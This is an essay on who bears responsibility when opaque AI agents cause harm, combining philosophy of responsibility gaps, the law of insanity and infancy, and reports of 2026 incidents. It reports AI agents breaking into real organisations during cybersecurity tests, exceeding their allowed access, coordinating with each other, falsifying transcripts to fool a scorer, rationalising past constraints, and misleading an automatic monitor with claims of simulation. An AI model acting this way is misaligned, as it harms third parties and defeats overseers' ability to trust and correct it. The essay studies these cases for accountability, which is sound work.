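# Responsibility for Harm by Opaque AI Agents and the Law of Impaired Capacity

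## What is the difficulty when nobody can say why an AI agent did harm?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and acts on the world with little supervision of each step. Firms use agents to write software, handle correspondence and run equipment. When an agent does harm, sometimes neither its makers nor investigators can explain why. Courts have long dealt with people in a comparable state. A sleepwalker, a small child or a drugged man may do something terrible without the state of mind that ordinary blame requires, and judges have had to decide what follows for that person and for the people nearby. How much of that law applies to the companies and people behind an AI agent is unsettled.

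Suppose a developer trains a model, and a deployer sells a building-control service that runs on it. The user, who manages an apartment block, tells the agent to cut the month's energy bill. During a cold spell, the agent switches off the heating in one flat, and the elderly resident suffers hypothermia, resulting in a loss of $900,000. The log shows the command, but nobody can establish why the agent gave it.

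The developer is the organisation that trains the model the agent runs on. The deployer builds the model into a service and decides what the agent may reach and do. The user is the person or firm that gives the agent its task. Opacity means that nobody can establish why an agent did what it did, even if what it did is known.

The agent may have been trying to save money on heating because the manager had asked for savings, but the same log fits other explanations. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists several ways an agent can depart from its user's instructions: misalignment (pursuing something other than what people wanted from it), prompt injection (text that an outsider plants and the agent treats as an instruction), hallucination and plain error. Misalignment would point towards the developer, a planted instruction towards the outsider and whoever left the agent exposed to it, and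 a badly worded task towards the manager. Without knowing why the agent acted, it is hard even to decide whose conduct to examine first.

### Blame, crime and compensation

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three things here, and they have different requirements.

Moral blame is what the resident's family might fairly direct at someone. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) gives three conditions for it. The person must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They must have done the act or caused the consequence. And they must have known, or should have known, that it was wrong or would have unacceptable consequences.

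Criminal liability, which exposes a person to conviction and punishment, ordinarily requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness, or for some offences negligence. If an offence is defined by a result, such as injury, the prosecution must also prove that the act caused it.

Civil liability is a duty to pay. In an ordinary negligence claim, the resident would have to show that a defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the loss. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault, so the resident would not have to show a failure to take reasonable care but would still have to show causation.

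The states of mind on these lists belong to human beings. Emails and testimony can show what the manager knew or what the deployer's engineers discussed before launch just as well when the agent is opaque. But opacity makes causation harder to prove, since a claimant who cannot say why the agent cut the heating may struggle to tie the command to anybody's particular mistake. It also makes it harder to judge what people should have known, because the danger they should have guarded against is poorly understood.

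### How responsibility seems to drain away

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no human meets the usual conditions for blame. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004), a paper about learning machines. The paper starts from the widely accepted principle that responsibility requires control. A person has this kind of control only if they know the particular facts about the action and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them.

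For ordinary machines, the principle implies that the operator is responsible for what happens when the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible when it doesn't. The maker transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which tells the operator what to expect. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

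A learning machine upsets the rule first for its maker. The programmer of a conventional program writes each statement and can inspect and correct it. The designer of a neural network sets up a training process that produces a large matrix of numerical weights. Nobody can read these weights directly, so people learn what the matrix contains by feeding it test inputs and watching the outputs. If the machine keeps learning in service by trial and error, mistakes are part of how it works, and the designer has to permit them. One of Matthias's examples is an adaptive lift in an office tower that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a missed meeting and the loss of a considerable sum. The lift had altered its own parameters to suit the building's traffic. Its manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay, so Matthias concludes that the manufacturer cannot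 justly be held responsible for it.

Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender. If its programmers warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets, the risk passed to whoever sent it into battle. A system that learns and chooses for itself will also at some point do things its programmers neither encouraged nor foresaw. Sparrow thinks that blaming them for those things, even if they gave no warning, would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

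The remaining candidate is whoever set the machine to work, which means the commanding officer in Sparrow's case and the manager, or for some purposes the deployer, in the heating case. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that shells may land off target, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unreliable but resists it for weapons that select their own targets, because the officer's orders influence what such a weapon does without determining it. The more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for its choices. Matthias adds that supervision often cannot close this gap in responsibility. A person cannot usefully oversee a machine that has better information or works too fast, and if an expert could supervise every machine, few people would need the machine. The manager in the heating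 case presumably bought the service to avoid having to monitor the heating.

Sparrow doubts that the machine itself could take the blame, because he thinks that to hold someone responsible is to regard them as a fit object of punishment or reward. On his account, punishment has to make its object suffer in a way that other people would find morally serious, and it is hard to see dismantling a robot as punishment.

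This leaves nobody to hold responsible for the harm a machine does. Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up such machines and would have to find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility. Sparrow drew the opposite practical conclusion for weapons. He argued that armies should not deploy autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death.

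These papers differ from the heating case in two ways. First, Matthias's most persuasive examples were machines that rewrote themselves while in use. Many present agents run on a model whose training ended before the deployer received it, and their unpredictability has other sources. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* lists the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, the text the model generates, and whatever comes back from tools, sensors and other agents. The deployer chooses much of this. Second, more parties could be responsible than the maker and operator Matthias considered. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of AI agents, asks whether responsibility should lie with an agent's owner, the user who triggered the behaviour or the deploying organisation, but does not settle the question.

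Sparrow's argument also does not depend on opacity. He stipulates that the aircraft had reasons for the bombing, and the responsibility gap still appears because the humans could not predict or control what it would do. In the heating case, they also cannot explain afterwards why the agent acted as it did. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat the complexity of an agent's decision-making as an obstacle to finding out who is to blame, which is a different problem from there being nobody to blame. The two problems are easy to confuse, and a defendant may have a strong incentive to confuse them.

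### Answering for the risk

The main reply is that people can be responsible for risking harm even if they could not foresee the particular harmful act. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, gives the example of an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and dispatches it without trying to anticipate or reduce the dangers. Once the vehicle sets off, the engineer can neither control it nor predict its behaviour precisely, and it injures bystanders. Hardly anyone would say that the vehicle's autonomy excuses the engineer, who is to blame for not doing more to find and limit the risk.

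Königs does not deny that responsibility gaps exist, but argues that if a machine's autonomy does not excuse carelessness or malice, defenders of the gaps must describe the conduct that it does excuse. That conduct would have to be blameworthy if an ordinary machine had done the damage, but blameless because the machine was autonomous. Königs finds no such description in the literature. He notes one dissenter, the philosopher John Danaher, who holds that mere negligence is not enough for retributive blame. On that view, a gap could remain for punishment even where someone was plainly careless.

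Matthias partly anticipated the reply. In one footnote, he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but sets this aside as "a different point". In another, he considers the statistic that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, and dismisses it because a statistic is no guarantee against error. Statistics are useless if responsibility has to attach to the individual act, but a careful person would have consulted them if it can attach to the decision to expose people to a danger. The second view seems right, at least for negligence. For example, nobody thinks an artillery officer is excused because he did not know where a stray shell would fall.

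The reply has considerable support in the heating case. No one could have predicted that the agent would cut off that flat on that day, but it takes no insight into the model to see that a system that controls the heating and is told to spend less might leave somebody too cold. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, define agentic AIs as systems "capable and permitted" to take complex actions with little supervision. "Permitted" matters here because someone gave the agent control of the heating. Investigators can find out whether the deployer set a minimum temperature without examining the model, and a working minimum would have protected the resident whatever the agent's reason was. Faults in how the developer trained the model are much harder to establish this way, because the agent's unknown reason may be what would connect the fault to the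 harm.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks take the reply further and say that there are no responsibility gaps. They use the example of a drunk person who cannot control the harm he does but could have prevented it while sober. He lacked direct control at the time, but he can be blamed because he had indirect control earlier. In an earlier paper, *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) say that designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers and regulators can be indirectly to blame in this way. On their view, if none of them is to blame, the harm was an accident and there is no blame left to assign.

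Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, discusses a harder example, similar to the heating case. A care home uses adaptive robots to help residents out of their chairs. A resident states his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower runs outside, and for no discernible reason the robot pulls far too hard and wrenches his shoulders and wrists. The people who designed and used the robot were careful. Porter grants that nobody had the usual control or knowledge at that moment. He traces responsibility back to the decision to delegate, which the people who designed and approved the robot share with the people who put it to work. They also deserve blame if they were negligent in making that decision, or if the purpose of the delegation did not justify the risk it imposed on others.

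If everyone passes that test, nobody is to blame, which is an ordinary result. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of anyone's, and society bears the cost. But the resident is less able to absorb a loss than a space agency is, and if the inquiry ends with "nobody's fault", the resident who was harmed by the cold must bear the $900,000 loss.

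Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that people must still answer for a harm even when nobody can explain it. A lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck must give the parents an account if they demand one. For Kiener, anyone who causes a harm they had an obligation to guard against is answerable in this way, even if they were not at fault and contributed only a little. Many people may therefore be answerable for harm done by an AI system, each of them in full. Answering does not require a detailed explanation of what happened, so the developer, the deployer and the manager would still have to answer to the resident even if they did not know why the system acted as it did. Kiener concedes that most philosophers do not recognise this form of responsibility. It also does not determine whether anyone owes compensation.

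### Why look to the law of impaired capacity

The reply is to look at what people did earlier rather than at the moment of harm, as criminal and civil courts have long done in cases involving human beings. When a driver has a seizure at the wheel, courts ask whether the driver knew that seizures were likely, and when a child sets fire to a barn, they ask who left the matches out. From such cases, courts have developed working rules about when incapacity excuses a person and when earlier fault defeats the excuse.

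Human minds are opaque too. Matthias remarks in a footnote that people cannot look into one another's heads, and that examinations and psychological tests exist because knowledge and intentions have to be inferred from behaviour. Courts make such inferences daily, and they have rules for what to do when the inference fails. Sparrow compares robot weapons to child soldiers, a case of limited capacity. Child soldiers choose and act, so their commanders do not fully control them, but they do not understand enough to bear the responsibility themselves. Sparrow expects robot weapons to be in the same uneasy position for the foreseeable future.

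The comparison can be drawn in two ways. In the first, the agent is the impaired actor. The agent that switched off the heating is like the child or the sleepwalker, and if it cannot be blamed, the next question is which people had charge of it, gave it the means, or set it going. In the second, a human being pleads impairment. The manager says, "I could not have known what it would do and I could not have stopped it", relying on the agent's opacity as the driver relies on a blackout. The question is then whether the plea is true, and whether the manager's own earlier choices undermine it.

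If the agent is like a small child, that is a reason to look harder at the adults, because a child's incapacity has never by itself excused the adult who handed over the matches. Comparing the manager to a driver incapacitated without warning is instead a reason to excuse the manager. A defendant who says "the system malfunctioned, so nobody is to blame" confuses the two comparisons by treating the agent's incapacity as the defendant's own.

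## How much of a harmful act by an agent can investigators reconstruct?

When a company says that nobody knows why its agent did harm, it may mean that nobody knows what the agent did, what reasoning led up to the act, or what in the model's training made it prone to act that way. Investigators have different evidence for each. In the heating case, the log records the command, so investigators know what the agent did. Any text that the agent generated before the command might show that it assumed the flat was empty. Neither the log nor the text could show what in the model's training led it to make that assumption during a cold spell.

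Three sets of incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how much investigators can reconstruct. All of them began in cybersecurity tests, in which a tester asks a model to break into a practice target to measure how dangerous the model could be. In each case, agents targeted real people or organisations instead. The testers had switched off filters that normally block such attacks, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often agents do harm in ordinary use. The testers had also kept much fuller records than a building-control firm probably would, so their results are probably close to the best that anyone can do at present.

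### What the agents did

In July 2026, agents that the AI developer OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave three outside researchers six days on its premises to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

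To check how complete this record was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most transcripts had small pieces missing, so they estimated that they had captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

That is a good record of a very large event, but the agents had tampered with it. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had at some point made the record show one action while it carried out another. Every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer they thought would read the transcripts, rather than to mislead a later inquiry, but false entries are a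 problem for investigators either way.

The three investigators could not read all the material in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. These AI analysts once overlooked a large amount of data and once invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues caught some of these errors, expect that others remain, and could not rule out that the AI analysts had lied to them.

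Establishing which agent caused the break-in is harder than establishing that it happened. One agent found working login details and later a way to extract data. Another copied its method and shared the result, and a third gained the ability to run programs on Hugging Face's servers. A coordinator also sent hundreds of assignments to other agents during the wider effort to cheat the test. Researchers sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The record shows this kind of influence, but it doesn't identify one agent or step without which the attack would have failed. There may not have been one, since hundreds of agents were trying similar things.

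Investigators also have to find out that an incident happened. In July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. That search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic scan picked out and found no further case of similar severity. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, learned of its own incident because its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

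### What the agents wrote before they acted

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called the chain of thought, is the closest thing investigators have to an agent's own account of why it acted. Agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, wrote openly that their actions were unethical and outside their task. They joined in anyway because they expected the shared effort to be useful and were inclined to help other agents.

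The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. After reading the agents' transcripts and messages, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and the test's designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were.

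Anthropic's experience suggests that investigators should not take such text at face value. In the four incidents it studied, Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic more or less treated this as what the model believed, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said about them.

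In several experiments, Mythos 5 changed its judgment about whether the system was real. In one, researchers took each piece of evidence the model had received during the incident and showed it, without the surrounding context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly said so in about 1% of cases during the incident. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers asked the copies the question directly, while the original model was busy with its task and often did not address it. But in 72% of cases, the original had described the evidence as part of a simulation. The model could evidently recognise signs of a real system, but during the incident it mostly took them as signs of a simulation.

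The models' answers to questions were just as unstable. The researchers paused the transcript at various points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be harming real systems. It admitted the possibility in 13% of answers normally, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note that no operator would read. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had none.

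None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. The results fit an honest mistake made worse by thousands of lines of earlier context, but they also fit a convenient misreading that let the task continue. The written reasoning does not settle which it was, and in a human defendant that could be the difference between an accident and recklessness.

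An agent's recorded reasoning can make a reviewer's job harder. Anthropic tried an automatic monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because references to a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half.

### Replaying the decision

Investigators can restore an agent's transcript up to the moment before the harmful act, change one detail, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it does the same thing. This tests what the act depended on without relying on the agent's explanation. Investigators can't run the same test on a sleepwalker because they can't recreate the original episode.

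The method worked well on Opus 4.7. In replays with nothing changed, the model engaged with the real company's site about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. So the attack depended on the model assuming it had permission, rather than on it mistaking a real company for an imaginary one. This agrees with what the model wrote at the time.

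When Mythos 5's written reasoning changed, its conduct did not always change with it. Anthropic replayed the point at which the model was about to commit to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on at about the same rate, roughly 45%. It stopped pursuing that route altogether only when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. The model's professed belief that its target was real seems to have affected its conduct only when it was certain.

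In the UK incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. In August, the UK AISI was unsure how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people. The institute's technical paper that month counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 test attempts, according to Willison, a software developer who quoted it on his weblog. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine among 43 runs with Mythos 5. These nine are included in the 19 if Anthropic and the institute counted in the same way.

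Researchers at UK AISI then built simulated copies of the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) add that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. These results are strong evidence against the excuse that the agent thought it was only a game.

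The institute's result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that the model did stop when told plainly that the situation was real. Anthropic edited one line into an existing transcript, where it appeared to come from the system the model was using, while the institute ran simulated versions of a different task. The model may give more weight to a technical message than to a description of its target, or the nature of the task may matter. In any case, a replay can be sensitive to details that nobody thought important, and one set of replays is not enough to establish what an agent would have done.

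Another weakness of replays, which may be impossible to remove, is that they are simulations and a model can correctly conclude this. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays but also more often said they were being tested. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are not real.

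Even a perfect replay shows only how often an agent acts a certain way, while investigators usually want to explain a single event. One of Anthropic's unreleased research models broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of attempts. With a made-up company name, it never did. The real name therefore made stopping possible, but the model may have stopped that time by luck rather than out of conscience or caution.

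### Looking inside the model

If investigators could read a model's internal activity directly, they would not have to trust its account of itself. Anthropic used two tools to read this activity. One describes in ordinary prose what a pattern of internal activity appears to represent. The other measures how closely the activity resembles the pattern that usually comes before a particular word, such as "probably".

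Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the prose tool indicated that the model was representing its surroundings as real, although nothing in the nearby text questioned the simulation. Patterns associated with words of uncertainty were also slightly more common where the model called its surroundings simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparable text (8.2%). Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down.

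Anthropic rightly regards this as weak evidence. The prose tool can produce false descriptions. Also, when it described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the tool may only have been describing that text.

The internal readings still give some reason for optimism, because they agreed with the questioning and the isolated evidence and did not depend on the model being honest. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an earlier study of another Claude model, Mythos Preview, in which researchers found an internal pattern that they associated with guilt and shame over wrongdoing. The pattern was active while the model went ahead with the act. If findings like this became reliable, they would come close to direct evidence of a guilty mind, which courts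 can only infer in human beings. For now, "guilt" is the researchers' label, and nobody has yet shown that the pattern plays the part in a model that guilt plays in a person. Anthropic says that it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, so more experience with the newer tools could change that ranking.

### What training contributed

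Developers shape an agent's behaviour partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. The model can pick up a tendency that nobody intended. To find its source, investigators would have to search an enormous number of attempts for something that may have had only a small effect each time.

The outside researchers at OpenAI did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, because the terms they had agreed with the company excluded that question. They record one researcher's remark that the agents had received some training in collaborating with other agents, which might explain why they took instructions from one another so readily. Following up that remark was also out of scope.

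Anthropic searched training records for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way past it. It found mild versions in 3.4% of episodes early in Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in the process. The decline suggests that training was not rewarding the habit. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the ground that its surroundings were simulated. It was right about the simulation, because the websites it was using were mock-ups. Anthropic suspects that such experience may incline a model to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure, but found no single root cause.

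The investigation found that one human decision, Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release, probably made things worse. Anthropic had trained two versions. One practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The other was trained without those tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on tests for misalignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

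Later, the researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake made on imperfect information, and thinks it likely helped make the model unusually misaligned.

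This finding matters most for dividing responsibility. Nobody can trace the publication of that package to a particular episode in training, but the company can say which safeguard it left out, what its tests showed at the time and why it preferred the other version. Whether that choice was careless is an ordinary question about human conduct, and someone could argue it either way from the documents. The link between the choice and the harm is weaker, because the experiment shows that the missing tasks affected a tendency but can't show that including them would have prevented the incident.

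### Which gaps will last

Some gaps in the evidence will remain however much the science advances. During the Hugging Face attack, the machines running the agents sometimes reset themselves and wiped recent activity from the transcripts. Chance also permanently limits what investigators can explain. If they replayed the heating agent's decision a hundred times and it switched off the flat's heating five times, they would have measured a danger that the deployer could have reduced. But they might never find a better explanation than chance for why it happened that night.

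Ignorance about a model's internal activity, and about how training shaped it, looks more temporary. Researchers can return to both questions with better tools if the developer keeps the model, its earlier versions and its training records. Deleting this material makes the ignorance permanent. Anthropic could test the effect of the missing tasks only because it still had the version from midway through training.

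The remaining gaps come from decisions about what to record and who could see it. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available, so the outside researchers had to estimate them. The researchers also could not run replays on the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. The company also chose which dates the outside researchers could examine and could redact what they wrote. It published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

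Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected to these limits. One wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates air crashes. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the researchers back when their material proved too thin. There may be good security reasons to encrypt a model that has just attacked another company, but a company that holds the key can still decrypt the model if investigators need it.

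In the heating case, the useful records would cost little to keep by comparison. The deployer could keep its standing instructions, the sensor readings and anything the agent wrote before issuing the command. The developer could keep the exact version of the model that was running, and the manager's request would be in the log. Investigators could then replay the night with the request worded differently, or with a note that an elderly person was at home, and count how often the agent turned the heating off. If the deployer and developer had chosen not to keep these records, that choice would be the reason no one could say why the agent did it.

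## When does the law excuse a person whose capacity was impaired, and when is the excuse lost?

Criminal courts presume that an adult defendant was sane and acted consciously. Other rules determine how much evidence is needed to rebut that presumption, who must produce it, and what happens to the defendant afterwards. These rules differ for children, people with delusions, sleepwalkers and people whose drinks were spiked.

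The usual explanation of these rules is that people deserve blame only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. The idea comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, and David Brink develops it in *Fair Opportunity and Responsibility* (2021). For Brink, people have this opportunity only if they can understand what they ought to do, can control their conduct accordingly, and are in circumstances that leave them a reasonable chance to do so. A man who thinks he is stabbing the devil lacks understanding, and a driver having a seizure lacks control. A woman who steals because a gang has threatened to kill her has both abilities but little chance to use them.

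Morse (2023), in *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, a review of Brink's book, doubts that the phrase "fair opportunity" adds anything. On this view, a person who had the relevant abilities and circumstances is responsible, and there is no further question to decide. That seems right for a single case, but the general idea of fair opportunity explains why courts care about understanding and control rather than, say, good character, and why they look back to a time when the person could still have avoided the harm.

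### Children

The rule for children is the simplest. In England and Wales, nobody under ten can commit a crime. The defence only has to establish the child's age, and the rule applies even if prosecutors can show that a nine-year-old understood what she was doing. The local authority may still intervene in her care. Civil law determines separately whether she, or an adult who should have been watching her, must pay for the damage.

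English courts used to presume that a child aged 10 to 13 was incapable of crime unless the prosecution proved that the child knew the act was seriously wrong. In *C v DPP* (1995), police found a 12-year-old holding the handlebars of a motorcycle while another boy worked at its padlock with a crowbar, and the 12-year-old ran away. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, kept the presumption and thought that running away proved little, because children also run when they have merely been naughty. Parliament abolished the presumption in 1998, and in *R v JTB* (2009) the House of Lords held that this had abolished the defence too. A ten-year-old now has only the same defences as an adult.

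Any fixed age of criminal responsibility will be wrong for some children. *The Fundamentals of the Insanity Defence* (Grainger, 2025) accepts this because the relevant abilities come in degrees and the law must draw a line somewhere. The older approach of assessing each child individually was fairer in principle, but magistrates had to guess whether a boy knew he had done wrong from the fact that he ran away.

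### Insanity

In January 1843, a wood-turner named Daniel M'Naghten shot Edmund Drummond in the back on a London street, mistaking him for the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel. Garvey (2018) writes in *Agency and Insanity* that M'Naghten believed Peel's Tory party was persecuting him and would not be satisfied until he was dead, and that he had asked the police and his member of parliament for help but got none. The court acquitted him as insane, and he spent the rest of his life in asylums. Queen Victoria was displeased, partly because a man who had tried to kill her three years earlier had escaped conviction on the same ground. She prompted the House of Lords to ask the judges to state the law. Part of their answer, known as the M'Naghten Rules, still defines insanity in England.

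Under the Rules, the defendant must have had a "defect of reason, from disease of the mind", and because of it either not known what he was doing or not known that it was wrong. Grainger's example of the first is a gunman who fires into a crowd believing it is a flock of geese. English courts read "wrong" narrowly. In *R v Windle* (1952), a man who had given his wife a fatal dose of aspirin told the police that he supposed they would hang him for it. The court upheld his murder conviction because he had known that killing her was illegal, whatever he believed about its morality.

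M'Naghten may well have known that it was a crime to shoot the prime minister, so he might not qualify as insane under the test named after him. Garvey thinks something is wrong with any theory of insanity that implies M'Naghten was sane.

The defendant has to prove insanity on the balance of probabilities, which reverses the usual burden. In *Criminal Liability* (2013), the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, points out that a jury must therefore convict a defendant it thinks was 51% likely to be sane, although it plainly has a reasonable doubt. The standard is higher in American federal courts, where a defendant must prove insanity by "clear and convincing evidence", as Morse and Hoffman (2007) note in *The Uneasy Entente Between Insanity and Mens Rea*.

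A defendant who successfully pleads insanity in England's Crown Court, which tries serious offences, receives a special verdict of "not guilty by reason of insanity". This is not a conviction, so the judge cannot sentence the defendant. The judge can release him outright, order up to two years' supervision, or send him to hospital, if necessary with a restriction on his release. The Law Commission estimated that around 30 such pleas succeeded each year, and suspected that the label "insane" and the prospect of detention deterred defendants from using the defence.

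The Model Penal Code, which American lawyers drafted in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, has a more generous test. A defendant is not responsible if mental disease or defect left him without "substantial capacity" either to appreciate that his conduct was criminal or wrongful, or to conform his conduct to the law. "Substantial" means he need not have lost the capacity completely, and "appreciate" suggests more than just knowing the rule. The second alternative gives a defence to someone who understood that his conduct was wrong but could not stop himself.

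The control limb of the Code's test lost support in 1982, when a jury applying the test acquitted John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan. The prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Hinckley was sane. Congress then removed the control limb from federal law and moved the burden of proof to the defendant. The main American associations of psychiatrists and lawyers also recommended abolishing control tests, and Morse says that only a minority of jurisdictions now have one.

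Morse does not object in principle to excusing people who cannot control themselves, but he argues that nobody has an agreed account of this inability or a way to tell "could not" from "did not". A drug addict who would abstain if someone threatened to kill him is responding to incentives, so his drug use is unlike a reflex. Brink replies that a fair test should consider ordinary circumstances rather than death threats, and Morse accepts this. But he still thinks that nearly all the people who deserve to be excused have impaired understanding.

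Morse's best example is Andrea Yates, a Texas mother who drowned her five children because she believed that Satan would otherwise torture them in hell for eternity. The first jury convicted her, and some people blamed the lack of a control test in Texas. Morse thinks the fault was too narrow a view of what it means to know that an act is wrong. A second jury acquitted her under the same test. An error at the first trial makes the two verdicts hard to compare, but the second shows that a test of understanding can cover such a case. The exact wording of the test may matter less than lawyers suppose. Garvey cites research which found that California's move from the Code's test to M'Naghten in 1982 did not affect how often defendants used the plea.

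### Excuse and exemption

Morse and Hoffman describe infancy and insanity as classic excuses. Grainger, following the legal theorist Andrew Simester, thinks they are exemptions, meaning the person is not a fit subject for criminal blame in the first place.

In Grainger's example of duress, Luke threatens to kill Matt unless he hits Victor, and Matt hits him. Matt did wrong, because Victor had done nothing to deserve it, but duress is an excuse, so the court considers Matt's reasons and may decide that an ordinary person would have given in too. Courts do not ask this about an infant or an insane person. They do not consider whether M'Naghten's fear of the Tories was reasonable, or whether a sensible five-year-old would have lit a match. Grainger compares such defendants to a tiger that eats its keeper, because nobody would think of excusing the tiger.

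The distinction matters in murder cases. Many jurisdictions do not accept duress as a defence to murder, on the view that a person should resist even a terrible threat rather than kill someone innocent. A similar limit on insanity would make no sense, because a defendant who pleads insanity claims to have been unable to weigh such things properly.

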